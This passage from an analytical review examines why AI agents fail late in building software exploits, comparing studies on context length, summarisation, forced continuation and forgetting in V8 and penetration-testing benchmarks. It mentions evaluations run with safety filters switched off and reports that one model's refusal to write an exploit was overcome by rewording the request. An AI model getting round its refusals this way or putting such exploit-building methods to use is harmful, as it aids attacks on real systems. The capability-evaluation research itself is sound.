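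Claude Sonnet 4.6's results hint at which steps those were, because it did better after Anthropic removed the two best flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic hypothesises that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised these flaws as promising but couldn't turn them into exploit primitives, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone. If so, the model lacked the skill to exploit the two flaws and misjudged when to move on. Forgetting could still have contributed to other failures.

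In Anthropic's internal test on open-source software, as in ExploitBench, the models differed most at the later stages. With one run on each of about 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 got no further than a single crash at the third level.

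### Cloudflare's account of combining flaws

Cloudflare saw something similar outside a benchmark. It ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and ran other leading models in the same scaffold. The other models found many of the same flaws and sometimes reasoned about them better than Cloudflare had expected, but they tended to stop after describing a flaw and explaining why it mattered. Mythos Preview also combined several minor flaws into one serious exploit and tested whether it worked.

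Cloudflare observed that the other models stopped. It inferred that Mythos Preview can make connections that they can't, but gave no counts or success rates to support this. It also decided against a direct benchmark comparison because it considered Mythos Preview a different kind of tool.

Safeguards could also explain the unfinished chains. The additional safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI put on their generally available models restrict requests such as writing a working exploit, and Cloudflare's version of Mythos Preview lacked them. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's default filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main tests under special access programmes that switched these filters off. Cloudflare doesn't say whether it had such access to the other models.

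Even Mythos Preview sometimes refused. In one case it confirmed several serious memory flaws and then declined to write a demonstration exploit, but gave a different answer when Cloudflare reworded the request. A model may therefore leave a chain unfinished because it refuses to continue rather than because it lacks the ability.

The scaffold may also have favoured Mythos Preview, because Cloudflare used that model to adapt the scaffold to the model's strengths. Cloudflare's report is good evidence that security engineers noticed a practical difference in how the models built exploit chains, but weak evidence about what caused it.

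### What training could explain

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for it. The same progress also made the model better at repairing flaws. They don't list context as a cause, but "autonomy" could include persistence, recovery from errors and keeping track of a long task, so their account doesn't rule out context.

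Anthropic discloses little about how it achieved this progress. Its system card lists the training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Anthropic says it used "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to shape the model's behaviour, but not how much of this involved code, security or long tasks. It also reports that its models have recently improved faster than before, and attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved but withholds the details as research-sensitive, except for what it showed outside reviewers.

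Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. A specific advance in training could produce a jump like Mythos Preview's, but we can't tell from the index whether that advance was in reasoning, carrying out long tasks or using long texts.

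Long-context ability was not new either. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 already listed long-context reasoning, software engineering and agentic tasks among that model's strengths. Two months later, Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6 in all three. OpenAI has named one method, the compaction training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but that model also improved in other ways.

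Effective context is partly a result of training, so training is not really a rival to the context explanation. If a developer rewards a model for completing software projects that take hundreds of turns, the model may learn to write better code, notice failed attempts, keep going and use findings from much earlier. All of these skills would help it build exploits, and one training run would improve them together.

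A more skilled model can also need less context for the same task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with 226,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% with 1.11 million. A model that takes a more direct route has a shorter history to search, with fewer failed attempts in it. It may therefore appear better at handling long histories only because its own are shorter.

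Outsiders can't separate these effects by comparing finished models, even in an identical scaffold. A developer could train two copies of the same model, give only one of them extra training on long texts, and run both on ExploitGym. That would show how much of the gain comes from effective context, but it requires access to the training process. Outsiders can, however, change how much of its own history a finished model receives.

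## Changing the size of the working context

Kang and colleagues ran one model on the same exploit tasks with two limits on its working context. This avoids the main weakness of comparisons between models.

The tasks come from ExploitBench, but runs could last up to 2,000 turns instead of 300. Both models in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, are open-weight and have million-token context windows. They normally compacted their history when it reached 850,000 tokens.

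### One model, two thresholds

Kang and colleagues lowered the limit to 250,000 tokens for the threshold test. They tested only DeepSeek, running it three times on each of 21 V8 flaws. A run's score is the number of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities it demonstrates, and a run that achieves arbitrary code execution scores 16.

They made the comparison twice, once with ordinary summaries and once with their own method, SCoRe. With ordinary summaries, the model compacts its history only at the threshold. SCoRe also restarts the agent from a summary when the agent repeatedly tries to stop, and it changes how negative conclusions are worded in the summary.

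| Method | Threshold (tokens) | Mean score out of 16 | Standard deviation across flaws | Compactions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 850,000 | 5.95 | 2.90 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary summaries | 250,000 | 5.68 | 2.69 | 17.1 |
| SCoRe | 850,000 | 6.65 | 3.26 | 13.0 |
| SCoRe | 250,000 | 5.49 | 2.17 | 18.2 |

Cutting the threshold to less than a third lowered the mean score by 0.27 points with ordinary summaries and by 1.16 points with SCoRe. Scores vary so much from flaw to flaw that chance could produce a small difference. The standard error of the difference between two thresholds is:

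standard error = √[(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂) / *n*]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, *n* is 21, and *r* is the correlation between the flaws' scores at the two thresholds, which Kang and colleagues don't report. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously if it exceeds two standard errors. The drop of 0.27 points would meet that standard only if *r* were at least 0.98, which is unlikely with only three runs per flaw. The drop of 1.16 points would need an *r* of about 0.6, which is plausible because some flaws are harder than others at any threshold. The drop with ordinary summaries may therefore be noise, while the drop with SCoRe is probably real.

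The drop with SCoRe is harder to interpret, though, because the lower threshold also stopped the method from working as intended. At 850,000 tokens, only 4% of its compactions happened because the history had reached the threshold. At 250,000 tokens, 78% did, so SCoRe behaved much like ordinary summaries and got a similar score. Its loss splits into three parts:

1.16 = 0.70 + 0.27 + 0.19

SCoRe led ordinary summaries by 0.70 at the higher threshold and trailed them by 0.19 at the lower one, while ordinary summaries lost 0.27 between the two. On this reading, most of the drop comes from SCoRe losing its lead. But the lead may depend on a large working context, since 65% of the restarts that followed repeated stopping at the higher threshold came after the history had passed 250,000 tokens.

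Kang and colleagues speculate that compaction loses information, and that an agent may need to work for a long time in a single context window to build on earlier attempts at a complex exploit. In one SCoRe run, DeepSeek restarted at turn 1,472 and then worked without interruption until it reached 850,000 tokens, raising its score from 11 to 14. This single run was chosen to illustrate the method, and the agent might have made the same progress with more frequent summaries.

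With ordinary summaries, the lower threshold also reduced the share of runs in which the agent went through a period of repeatedly trying to stop, from 97% at 850,000 tokens to 70% at 250,000. Wasting fewer turns should raise the score, but the score fell slightly, so the loss of information may have lowered it by more than 0.27 points.

The compaction counts also give a rough idea of how fast the history grew:

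17.1 compactions × 250,000 tokens / 2,000 turns ≈ 2,100 tokens per turn

At this rate, a 300-turn run would produce about 640,000 tokens and overflow a 200,000-token window before turn 100. Other models may produce more or less text per turn than DeepSeek.

### Stopping and continuing

A context window can limit a run only if the run lasts long enough to fill it. Kang and colleagues ran both models on all 41 flaws under ExploitBench's original stopping rule. Of the 246 runs, one ended because it reached the context limit and 233 ended because the model stopped. Nine others hit a limit on the length of a single reply, and three ended in technical errors.

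Opus 4.7 also stopped early in ExploitGym, but those results didn't show whether it could have achieved more. In this experiment, the scaffold prompted the agent to continue each time it tried to stop, and summarised the history at 850,000 tokens. On the 21 flaws, DeepSeek's mean score rose from 3.51 to 5.95 and MiMo's from 4.10 to 6.38. In 34 of 61 runs, DeepSeek gained at least one more capability after it first tried to stop.

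Continuing also got some agents past the V8 sandbox, where most models in the original study got stuck. Under the original rule, none of DeepSeek's 63 runs on these flaws obtained a general primitive, which works outside the sandbox. Ten did with continuation and ordinary summaries, and 14 with SCoRe. With SCoRe, DeepSeek achieved arbitrary code execution on two of the 21 flaws and MiMo on five. At least some models can therefore get past the sandbox if they keep working, although Lee and Brumley had described it as a limit of reasoning and not of budget.

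The rise of 2.44 points reflects both greater persistence and a much larger token budget. A DeepSeek run cost $0.21 on average under the original rule and $3.36 with continuation. The benefit shrank as runs went on. Across all 41 flaws, DeepSeek gained 1.57 capabilities on average between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 42% of its turns were attempts to stop.

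These results complicate OpenAI's claim that compaction lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max keep making progress "instead of collapsing when the window fills". DeepSeek and MiMo almost never filled their windows under the original rule, and they gained mainly from being made to continue. Compaction could matter more for a model with a smaller window, which would reach its limit sooner.

Letting runs continue can also change how models compare. Kang and colleagues calculated the share of the 16 capabilities that each model demonstrated in at least one of three runs per flaw. MiMo reached 67.0% with SCoRe and 2,000 turns, compared with 32.4% under the original rule. GPT-5.5 reached 58.6% on the same flaws with coaching and 300 turns. The budgets differ too much for these results to show that MiMo is the better model, but a large gap between two models may partly reflect when their runs ended.

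### Discarding the history

If an agent needs its earlier findings to make progress, deleting them should lower its score. In another condition, the scaffold deleted the conversation at 850,000 tokens instead of summarising it. It kept any exploit code that had demonstrated a capability, told the agent which capabilities it had achieved, and removed the other working files. DeepSeek scored 5.17, 1.66 points above its score under the original rule and about two-thirds of the gain from continuing with summaries.

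The deletion probably came too late for this result to be strong evidence against the context explanation. With ordinary summaries, DeepSeek compacted its history about 3.5 times in 2,000 turns, or roughly once every 570 turns. If the history grew at a similar rate here, the agent still had its full history while it made most of its progress. After the deletion, the saved exploit code still preserved some of its findings.

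Losing the history may have mattered more at the difficult stages. Only four of the 63 runs with deleted histories obtained general primitives, compared with ten of the runs with summaries. With numbers this small, chance could explain the gap, but the gap is in the direction that the context explanation predicts. An agent probably has more earlier work to draw on when it tries to leave the sandbox than when it first makes the program crash.

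### Premature verdicts in summaries

A summary can also mislead the agent. Kang and colleagues found that summaries often listed a capability as impossible when the agent had only failed to achieve it so far. In the garden-centre attack, for example, a summary might list logging in to the deliveries machine as impossible because the first few passwords didn't work. After compaction, the agent sees that conclusion but not all the attempts behind it.

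A separate language model searched 1,097 summaries for such verdicts. It found at least one in 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 summaries and rated 92% of the annotations as correct. Some of the verdicts were wrong, since in 61 cases across the two models an agent later achieved a capability that one of its summaries had called impossible.

Agents also stopped sooner when they restarted from a summary with a verdict of this kind. Among restarts that led to another attempt to stop, DeepSeek lasted an average of 66 turns with such a verdict and 116 without one. MiMo lasted 81 turns with one and 109 without. Kang and colleagues then compared runs on the same flaw and capability. DeepSeek achieved the capability in 10.6% of cases after a summary had ruled it out and in 21.8% when none had. For MiMo, the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%.

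These differences don't measure how much harm the verdicts caused, because an agent is more likely to call a capability impossible when the task is hard or the run is going badly. The last comparison is also uneven, because it counts any success in runs without a verdict but only successes after the verdict in runs with one. Kang and colleagues accept that the causal effect is unresolved.

SCoRe restarts the agent from a summary when it frequently tries to stop, and tells the model to record any conclusion that something is impossible separately, as unproven. With ordinary summaries, once DeepSeek began repeatedly trying to stop, it made no further progress before the next compaction or the end of the run in 96% of cases. One run ended up repeating the same sentences. SCoRe reduced attempts to stop from 33% to 4% of DeepSeek's turns.

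| DeepSeek on the 21 flaws, threshold of 850,000 tokens | Usual wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Restart only at the threshold | 5.95 | 5.32 |
| Also restart after repeated attempts to stop | 6.14 | 6.65 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that both changes contribute, because removing either one from SCoRe lowers the score. However, the version with tentative wording but without the earlier restarts scored 0.63 points below ordinary summaries. The wording may help only when the agent also restarts earlier. Alternatively, differences of this size may arise by chance, in which case SCoRe's lead of 0.70 points is also uncertain.

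The benefit of earlier restarts fits the context explanation in its strict sense. If DeepSeek uses a very long history badly, replacing it with a short summary should help. But the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found could also explain the benefit, because a history full of the agent's attempts to stop could make it stop again. A larger context window would not solve the problem in either case.

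### Comparing the sizes of the effects

All the effects in the next table are changes in DeepSeek's mean score on the same 21 flaws.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Continue after stopping, with summaries | 2.44 |
| Continue after stopping, with the history deleted at the threshold | 1.66 |
| Raise the threshold from 250,000 to 850,000 tokens, with SCoRe | 1.16 |
| Write ordinary summaries under set headings instead of in free form | 1.00 |
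| Use SCoRe instead of ordinary summaries, at 850,000 tokens | 0.70 |
| Raise the threshold from 250,000 to 850,000 tokens, with ordinary summaries | 0.27 |

With ordinary summaries, continuation had about nine times the effect of the larger threshold, and with SCoRe it had about twice the effect. Even the format of the summary mattered more than the threshold with ordinary summaries. DeepSeek scored 4.95 with free-form summaries instead of 5.95, although its working context could be just as large.

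The ratios depend on which settings Kang and colleagues compared. A limit of 250,000 tokens exceeds the entire context window of many earlier models, and a limit of 50,000 might have reduced performance much more. The gain from continuation would likewise have been smaller if the model had been less likely to stop.

Kang and colleagues used these 21 flaws because Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution on them, and they expected improvements to be hard to detect on flaws far beyond DeepSeek's ability. Mythos Preview had done so within 300 turns and without compaction, so a strong model can exploit every flaw in the sample in one fairly short run. Flaws that require a much longer history, if there are any in the benchmark, would be among the 20 left out of the threshold test.

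A more basic limitation is that changing the threshold gives DeepSeek a different amount of text without changing how well it uses that text. If DeepSeek uses text beyond 250,000 tokens poorly, a threshold of 850,000 will add little, and the result will reflect that weakness as much as the task's needs. A model with a larger effective context might benefit more from the same change.

### Other models and smaller windows

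In a similar experiment outside security, the threshold affected some models more than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* varied the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens in a single scaffold. The tasks included reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs without their source code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which accept about a million tokens, scored much the same at every threshold on these tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

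The number of compactions alone doesn't explain this difference. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to do worse after about eight. The paper suggests that newer models may write better summaries and resume from them more easily, or that models with million-token windows may have had more practice at continuing after compaction. Its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample was also small, with three research papers, two programs and two runs per task in each condition.

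Summary quality also mattered for some models here. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's barely changed. Two models with the same working context limit can therefore lose different amounts when they compact their context.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* argues that summarising an agent's history does little harm on such tasks because the goal is fixed and the agent's work survives in files. For contrast, it cites earlier results in which a GPT-5 agent that summarised its history scored 70.5 on a web-research test but only 0.1 on a test whose answers depend on almost every line of the input. Building a V8 exploit probably falls between these extremes, because the source code and test programs stay on disk but an agent's reasons for abandoning an approach may exist only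 in its history.

A small enough window will stop almost any agent if the scaffold doesn't manage the history. *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025) tested agents on the defensive task of replacing a program's encryption with methods that should resist quantum computers. Qwen3.8 completed the task in 36 of 40 attempts with a 128,000-token window, but in only 4 of 40 with a 32,000-token window. With the smaller window, 21 attempts ended with context errors and the other 19 ended after repeated replies that the software couldn't interpret. The smaller window reduced completions mainly because the agent could not continue once the window was nearly full.

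Compaction can prevent some of these failures in security tasks. *CyberFactory* (2026), a paper on improving agents' security skills, compared several ways of handling the history with the same scaffold and time limit. Agents that used compaction solved 58.1% of tasks on the first attempt, more than agents that kept the full history or cut off old text. On tasks that took more than 40 tool calls, compaction raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points and reduced failures caused by a full context window by 11.7 points. If the entire gain came from runs that no longer ran out of room, nearly three in four of those runs succeeded.

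This supports OpenAI's account for agents that fill their windows, and it is compatible with the results for DeepSeek and MiMo, which usually stopped before filling theirs. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find and repair flaws, likewise lists filling the window and giving up after a few failed hypotheses as separate kinds of failure. Compaction directly addresses only the problem of a full window.

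Shortening an agent's history had little visible effect on its success in a small experiment on an earlier stage of exploitation. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a flaw in a program and write an input that crashes it. They tested each agent with and without a method that removes redundant or outdated parts of the history. With the method, the success rate stayed at 80% for the Codex scaffold and 100% for OpenCode, and fell from 50% to 40% for each of Cybench and EnIGMA. Each agent attempted ten tasks once, so a ten-point drop is one task. Causing a crash also takes far less work than gaining control of a program.

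The same study found a much larger difference between scaffolds. With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and no extra compression, OpenCode succeeded on all ten tasks, while Cybench and EnIGMA succeeded on five each. The two weaker scaffolds cut off old history, and Lu and colleagues suggest this may discard useful findings and force the agent to repeat its analysis. But the scaffolds also give the model different tools, so the results don't show how much the lost history contributed to the difference.

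Restarting a model with an empty context can improve results mostly by giving it extra attempts, rather than by managing context better. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) tested two small models on security puzzles. If an ordinary attempt failed, a supervising agent launched further attempts, each with an empty context, and received a short report on each one. The stronger model solved 39% of the puzzles this way, compared with 25% in a single ordinary attempt. But four independent attempts with no shared reports solved 38%, and five solved 41%. With the reports, the supervised agent used about 8,700 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 10,900 for four independent attempts.

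Some older models did worse when they received more text. *HackSynth* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2024) varied how much of each command's output its agent could use to update its summary. With two small models, results on one set of puzzles improved as the limit rose to 250 characters per command, then declined. On another set, useful information often came after a block of standard text, so the agent needed a higher limit.

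*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), which introduced PentestGPT-V2, came closer to measuring how well models use a long history of security work. It filled between 10% and 90% of the context window with real tool output and records of earlier work, then gave three models 50 instructions from simulated attacks. It reports that the extra text began to hurt performance at about 40% of the window, which would be roughly 51,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 80,000 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 400,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models date from 2024, and because their windows differ so much in size, the 40% figure is best treated as a rule of thumb. The instruction also came after the added text, so the test measured how much old output distracts a model, not whether the model can find and use a fact in it.

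## Testing whether agents forget what they found

An agent that fails late in an attack may have forgotten a fact it needed, or it may never have found it, as when agents in AgentCyberRange missed the credentials in the company wiki. In the earlier formula, *m* is the probability that an agent has and uses an old fact. This depends on both finding the fact and remembering it, so a low *m* is not enough to show poor memory.

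Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, separated the two. Their main task uses a small simulated environment with several web services and a remote-login service. The agent must find a file containing a randomly generated value, complete a fixed sequence of actions, and then use the value to get the final result. The sequence is 2, 8 or 20 actions long, and its length is the only intended difference between the three versions.

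The evaluation software records a checkpoint when the exact value appears in the output of a command or service. A run that never reaches this checkpoint provides no evidence about memory, because the agent had no value to remember. The success rate is therefore the product of two shares:

success rate = share of runs that see the value × share of those runs that finish

### The first runs

Shao and colleagues ran two Google models 15 times each, five times per version. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished all 15 runs and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 5. Flash seems to have trouble holding on to the value, until the result is split:

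5/15 = 6/15 × 5/6

Flash saw the value in only 6 runs and finished 5 of them, so forgetting the value could explain at most one of its ten failures.

Flash saw the value in one of the five 2-action runs, one of the five 8-action runs and four of the five 20-action runs. The length of the sequence can't have caused this difference, because the sequence starts after the agent sees the value. The counts imply that Flash finished at least three of the four 20-action runs in which it saw the value. Pro finished all five of its 20-action runs. The sample is small, but neither model had obvious trouble keeping one value through 20 actions.

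A second task shows that an agent's success rate can be lower in long runs without the agent forgetting what it found. The agent had to find a secret early and use it later. Flash succeeded in 4 of 5 short runs and 2 of 5 long ones. It found the secret in all five long runs, but in three it failed at an extra stage, found only in the long version, where it had to discover a further route through the services. In the two runs that got past this stage, it used the secret correctly.

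### A hint about which service to query

Shao and colleagues first tried the most direct test of forgetting, giving the agent the value again just before it needed it. Both runs got that far in only two of the five pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded with or without the reminder. The test provided almost no information because too many runs had already failed.

Shao and colleagues then looked for the earlier obstacle. In failed runs, Flash kept trying to use the remote-login service without credentials instead of exploring the web services, where it could have found the value. They wrote a hint that told the agent which services were web services and which was for remote login. The hint did not reveal the file, the value or any later step. For comparison, they wrote a message with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful information. The agent received one of the two messages,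 or neither, after its second completed command.

The main experiment used the 8-action version and 92 seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random details of a task, so runs with the same seed involve the same problem. Each seed had one run with the hint, one with the neutral message and one with no message. Technical faults spoiled five neutral-message runs, which left 87 complete pairs.

Flash saw the value in 83 of the 87 runs with the hint (95.4%) and in 57 of the 87 with the neutral message (65.5%). For 32 seeds, only one of the two paired runs saw the value, and in 29 of these pairs it was the run with the hint. If the hint had no effect, either run would be equally likely to be the one that saw the value, and a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million.

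The neutral message may have distracted the model slightly. With no message at all, Flash saw the value in 65 of 90 runs (72.2%), compared with 86 of the 90 matching runs with the hint. The hint's advantage is about 23 percentage points over no message, compared with 30 over the neutral message.

Once Flash had seen the value, it nearly always finished. Across all three conditions, 205 of the 210 runs that saw the value succeeded. Even if forgetting caused all five failures, *m* would be about 0.976 for runs of this kind. In a chain with eight steps that each need an old fact:

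0.976⁸ ≈ 0.82

Forgetting at this rate would end fewer than one run in five. For this model and task, then, most apparent forgetting was a failure to discover the value.

### The opposite result with a newer model

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same seeds, messages and limits. They set this plan before seeing any results from the newer model.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
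|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, with the hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Saw the value, with the neutral message | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Finished the task, with the hint | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Finished the task, with the neutral message | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
| Finished after seeing the value, all conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

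The newer model found the value almost every time without help, and the hint made it less likely to do so. In 19 of the 20 pairs with different outcomes, the model found the value only with the neutral message. Shao and colleagues don't explain why. The hint also seemed to lower the share of finished runs, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

More importantly for the context explanation, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in almost two-thirds of the runs in which it had seen the value. It is tempting to call this forgetting, but the agent still had to complete at least eight actions after seeing the value. If failures at these actions explain the whole loss, the success rate per action would be:

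0.361^(1/8) ≈ 0.88

An agent that never forgot the value but failed at 12% of the actions would produce the same result as one that performed every action correctly but lost the value 64% of the time. Later checkpoints record whether the agent completed the sequence and whether it then used the value correctly. Shao and colleagues don't report how many runs reached these checkpoints, and they say the study does not determine what caused the later failures.

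Memory may not be the whole explanation. Judging from the published totals, only about a quarter of runs with no message finished after seeing the value, compared with 40 of 90 runs with the neutral message. That message contained no useful information and came near the start of the run, so it is unlikely to have helped the model remember the value, but it might have affected how the model formatted its commands or how long it kept working. Shao and colleagues did not plan this comparison, so it is only tentative evidence.

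### Short runs and tight limits

These runs were much shorter than the attacks that the context explanation is meant to explain. Each run could last at most 120 turns and 90 commands, and each response could contain at most 1,024 tokens. Even at these limits, the model would have written only about 123,000 tokens:

120 turns × 1,024 tokens per turn = 122,880 tokens

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts about a million tokens, so a run with eight required actions would normally end well before the limit, even with command output included. The results therefore show that Flash can keep a value for a short time, but not what would happen after 500,000 tokens of logs or several compactions.

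The cap on response length may also have affected the two models differently. If the newer model reasons at greater length before it acts, the cap could cut off its commands, and a run ended after 12 consecutive replies in the wrong format. Shao and colleagues don't report how often commands were cut off or runs ended this way. A higher cap might prevent some of the newer model's failures even if its memory stayed the same.

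All three models are also from Google, and the difference between the two Flash models is a good reason not to generalise from either to Claude or GPT models. The task requires the agent to reuse only one value, whereas a real network may contain dozens of credentials, many of them useless, and the agent may not know which ones it will need.

### Failure counts from run transcripts

Some researchers have read the records of failed attacks and counted how often the agent forgot something. These counts cover more realistic attacks than the experiment by Shao and colleagues, but they rely on the researchers' judgement about why each run failed.

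The earliest count of failure causes, from the work that led to the first version of PentestGPT, supports the context explanation most strongly. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that researchers examined 195 trials with three models and found that lost session context was the leading cause of failure. They suggested that the models' small context windows might be the reason.

Later counts attributed a smaller share of failures to forgetting. For *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, two researchers independently classified 200 failed runs from five attack agents. They recorded forgetting when an agent had found credentials early but no longer had them when it needed them. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classified 56 runs that failed to gain full control of a practice machine. Each run used Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2 in one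 of three scaffolds, with up to 20 million tokens.

| Source | Runs classified | Forgetting | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* | 195 | 38% | All less common than forgetting |
| *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* | 200 | 18% | Missing tools or wrong syntax (26%), committing too early to one approach (16%) |
| Li and colleagues | 56 | 18% | Planning errors (52%), faulty code or commands (38%), giving up early (21%) |

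The two 18% figures measure slightly different things. Each run in the study of 200 has one cause of failure, while Li and colleagues could assign several to the same run. Ten of their 56 runs involved forgetting, and some of those ten may have failed for other reasons too.

Both studies also introduce an agent with its own external memory, so the researchers had some reason to look for forgetting. They still attributed less than a fifth of failures to it, which is fairly good evidence that it was not the main obstacle for these models. Forgetting also depended on the scaffold. Li and colleagues recorded it in 5 of 20 failed runs with Claude Code, but in only 1 of 17 with their own system, which stores its findings in a database.

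A small share of failures can still matter when success is rare. Only 4 of the 60 runs by Li and colleagues gained full control. If all ten runs that involved forgetting had succeeded with perfect memory, the total would have more than tripled, to 14. This is an upper limit, and the other 46 runs would still have failed.

The counts of forgetting could also be too low. If an agent fails to connect a password it found earlier with the right machine, someone reading the transcript might call this a planning error even if the cause was poor use of context. In the study of 200 runs, another 12% failed because the agent completed individual stages but could not join them into a chain. This category includes losing information between stages, so counting all of it as forgetting would raise the share for forgetting to 30% at most.

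*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* separates failures in which information has dropped out of the working context from failures in which the information is still there but the model doesn't use it. The security counts lack this distinction. A larger window could fix the first kind of failure, but only the second is a failure of effective context in the strict sense.

That study used a language model to classify more than 3,100 runs, none of them security attacks. The two kinds of memory failure and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of the failures, so memory alone accounts for less. The other 72.5% involved planning, misunderstood instructions, changes in the environment or earlier mistakes that accumulated. However, the paper reports that memory failures become more common as tasks get longer, which is what the context explanation predicts.

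Other studies rank the causes of failure without giving a separate share for forgetting. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) sorted failures on security puzzles into 21 categories. The most common were gaps in specialist knowledge, failure to turn a flaw into an exploit, and too little initial exploration. *CTFusion* (2026) tested agents in live security competitions. In most failed runs, the agent used up its budget, stalled or gave up. A run could end in any of these ways after the agent had forgotten something.

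*Reveree* (2026) examines how and where agents fail at reverse engineering. Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Opus ran out of budget in 85% of its failures. But when the researchers made Codex more persistent or gave Opus a larger budget, only 10 to 15% of the failed runs succeeded. Except on one set of puzzles, agents that failed had usually worked out the program's general structure but could not work out the details they needed. A lack of skill explains this pattern better than forgetting does.

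Some behaviour that resembles forgetting has a different cause. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) found that agents often repeated commands they had already completed, and grouped this with context loss. But an agent may repeat a command because it forgot the result, misunderstood it, or had no other idea. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes an agent that remembered an administrator's password from one machine and tried it on another, where it was invalid. In other runs, agents continued as if they had working credentials after every attempt to find some had failed. These agents held false beliefs about the network, and better memory of earlier text might not have corrected them.

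An agent may fail to reuse credentials for reasons other than forgetting them. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same target. Qwen reused credentials from one service on another in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%, but the Claude and Gemini models never did. These rates don't show whether Claude and Gemini found the credentials, needed them or considered trying them elsewhere.

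A full context more clearly caused trouble in one type of puzzle in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), where the agent had to build a long input piece by piece. As the input grew, it took up more of the context window, and the agent's reasoning became less consistent. The study attributes other failures to missing software, such as a browser that could display pages, and to agents overlooking flaws in an application's workflow.

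### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would combine the controls used by Shao and colleagues with histories as long as those of real attacks. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* reports the closest precedent, an experiment that padded the context with old tool output. Accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. Of the failures when the context was more than 40% full, 42% came from ignoring relevant earlier information, 31% from inventing tool output and 27% from choosing plausible but wrong commands. Only the first of these looks like forgetting. The experiment also tested single instructions, not whole attacks.

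A better test would start every run with the fact the agent needs already in its history. Researchers could save a long attack, including the agent's history and the state of the network, just before the step that requires a password the agent found earlier, and then continue from several copies. This would avoid the problem that spoiled the first reminder test, in which most runs failed too early.

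Some copies would have a long history and others a short one, but all would contain the same completed actions and the same fact. The extra text in the long copies should come from real attacks and include similar names and outdated passwords, since competing facts seem to do more harm than length alone. A third set of copies, with neutral text of the same length, would separate the effect of competing facts from the effect of length.

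Half the copies would also receive the password again just before the agent needs it, and the other half would receive a neutral message of the same length. If effective context is the main limit, the reminder should help much more when the history is long. If it helps just as much when the history is short, the agent probably has trouble recognising that the password is relevant. If it doesn't help at all, the agent more likely lacks the skill for that step.

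Reminding an agent of one password at the right moment also tells it which password to use. A second form of reminder could list everything the agent has found so far, without indicating which item is relevant. If only the single-password reminder helps, the agent's problem is choosing the right fact rather than remembering it.

If the reminder turned failure into success in 12% of pairs and success into failure in 2%, about 110 pairs of runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. At the $85 that AISI paid for a full range run, those 220 runs would cost less than $20,000, and continuing from saved copies would be cheaper. Testing one old and one new model from each of several developers would multiply the cost, but without older models the test could not show whether better use of context explains the improvement between generations.

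## External memory, planning and teams of agents

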